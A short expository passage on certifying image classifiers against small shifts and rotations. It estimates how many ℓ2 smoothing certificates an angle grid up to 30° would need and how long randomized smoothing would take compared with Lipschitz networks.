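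There are only 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, so researchers can check them all by running the classifier on each shifted image. Rotations are harder to check because the angle can take any value, and testing 31 angles leaves those in between untested. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers therefore bound the angle instead of the pixels.

A fine grid of angles with an ordinary ℓ2 certificate at each can close the gaps. Suppose moving an ImageNet picture by one pixel typically changes each value by 0.05, which makes the ℓ2 distance between the two images about 19. A rotation moves a typical pixel by about 91 times the angle in radians, so a certified radius of 0.5 covers about 0.017° on either side. Covering every angle up to 30° in both directions would take about 1,800 certificates. At the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed for each smoothing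 certificate, one photograph would take more than two days. A Lipschitz network could do it in seconds, but its radii are usually smaller. With either method, the label would have to stay the same at every angle on the grid.
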